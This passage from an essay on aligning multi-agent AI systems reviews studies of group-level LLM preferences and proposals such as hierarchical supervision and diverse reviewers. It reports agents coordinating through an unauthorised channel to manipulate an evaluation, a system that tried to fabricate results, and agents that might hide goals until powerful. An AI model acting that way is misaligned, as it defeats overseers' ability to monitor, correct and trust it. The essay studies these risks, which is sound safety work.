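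"Misaligned" here means only that a group holds the opposite view to the one it would reach from an even start, which needn't be harmful. The agents also saw only each other's positions, not their reasons. A group that exchanged arguments might abandon that view, or might find more persuasive reasons to keep it.

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) found that a group's size can change its preference too. Agents played a game in pairs, each choosing one of two words and scoring points if the words matched. Individual Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Individual GPT-4o agents had no preference between "White" and "African", but "African" won 63 percent of the time in the smallest groups shown and every time in the largest.

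The choice of word did no harm, and Flint and colleagues simulated the larger groups from the models' measured probabilities instead of running a model for every turn. But the group size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to around 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A developer who tested one agent, or a group of ten, could therefore misjudge how thousands would behave.

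### Building good aims into an institution

If good aims can survive when minds combine, stacking would make value loading easier. Developers would only have to align fairly weak agents, which people can still understand and check, and could then build a stronger system from them. Yudkowsky believed that a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano could do good things, but doubted that an AI would imitate a person closely enough. An AI that merely passed for human in conversation might differ in dangerous ways that nobody could detect.

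This hope depends on both capability and good aims carrying over to the group. If only capability carries over, people could build something powerful and harmful out of parts that had passed every test. If capability doesn't carry over, groups offer no shortcut, and developers will have to align individual minds that are smarter than any person.

Bostrom included *institution design* among the possible ways of loading values. This means organising a system of many agents so as to shape what the system does. He suggested starting with human-like agents that already have good motives, such as simulations of human brains, and making them cleverer in small steps. A few agents would receive each upgrade first, and a panel of agents without it would study the effects. The rest would get the upgrade only if the panel was satisfied. If the upgrade had corrupted the first few, they would receive no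 more and would lose their say in important decisions.

He also described a hierarchy in which weaker agents supervise cleverer ones. There is one police agent for every two workers, one higher officer for every two police agents, and so on upwards, with a few humans in charge of the whole. A thousand workers would need 500 + 250 + 125 + … overseers, which never adds up to more than 1,000, so supervision would at most double the cost. Each overseer could watch everything its subordinates did, and could pause them, delete them or return them to an earlier state. No human organisation has had such control over its staff. (Bostrom noted that it sounds like a horrible labour camp, and suggested using only volunteers if the agents had moral status.)

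It isn't clear that this would work. The panel could check its tests only on agents no cleverer than existing ones, but would then have to rely on those tests for cleverer agents, which might hide their goals until they were powerful. Careful testing also takes time that a developer in a race might not have. Bostrom warned that AI agents might coordinate with little or no communication, and that extra structure could create new ways for a system to fail.

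Still, structure can make a large difference. Suppose that each of 1,000 agents independently has a one in 1,000 chance of approving a harmful action. If any of them can act alone, there is a 63 percent chance that the action goes ahead. If three designated agents must all approve it, the chance falls to one in a billion. But if those three are copies with the same blind spot, the chance could still be close to one in 1,000.

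In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) therefore recommends using reviewers from different companies and, where possible, different model families, and recording each reviewer's judgement before they see the others'. This is one of seven principles he draws from research on human institutions. Others are letting people and agents appeal against decisions, and leaving humans in charge of a group's overall purposes. His paper and *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) both treat safety as a property of institutions as well as of individual models.

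But designers can't control everything, because agents also develop arrangements of their own. Törnberg describes how agents in a July 2026 OpenAI evaluation found an unauthorised way to communicate and began coordinating to manipulate the evaluation.

*Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) proposes relying on incentives instead of good motives. Property law makes stealing less attractive than trading without making people less greedy. The same approach could work for AI agents whose values nobody fully trusts, as long as the institution can detect and punish bad behaviour. It might be unable to do either if the agent is a superintelligence.

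There is a little evidence that structure can make a group more reliable than its members. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) describes a writing system that restricts what information each agent can see, much as a company separates the people who make payments from those who audit them. When the system wrote about its own features, the verification stage rejected six drafts in a row for plausible but unsubstantiated claims. When given an impossible assignment, the system at first tried to make up the results, but over five attempts it moved towards refusing and suggesting alternatives. These are anecdotes about a system that also helped write the paper, so they are much weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

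By contrast, the reviewers in the software teams that Shen and colleagues studied were programmers with work of their own, who tended to run the existing tests and approve whatever passed. This suggests that a reviewer whose only job is to find faults may do better, in AI groups as in human ones.

If someone did find a structure that kept an AI institution to good aims, those aims could last much longer than they would in any human institution. Human institutions drift as staff leave and their successors read the old rules differently. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an institution could instead store whole AI minds and ask them how its values apply to each new situation, using error correction to keep the copies from changing. But the same methods could also preserve mistaken aims.
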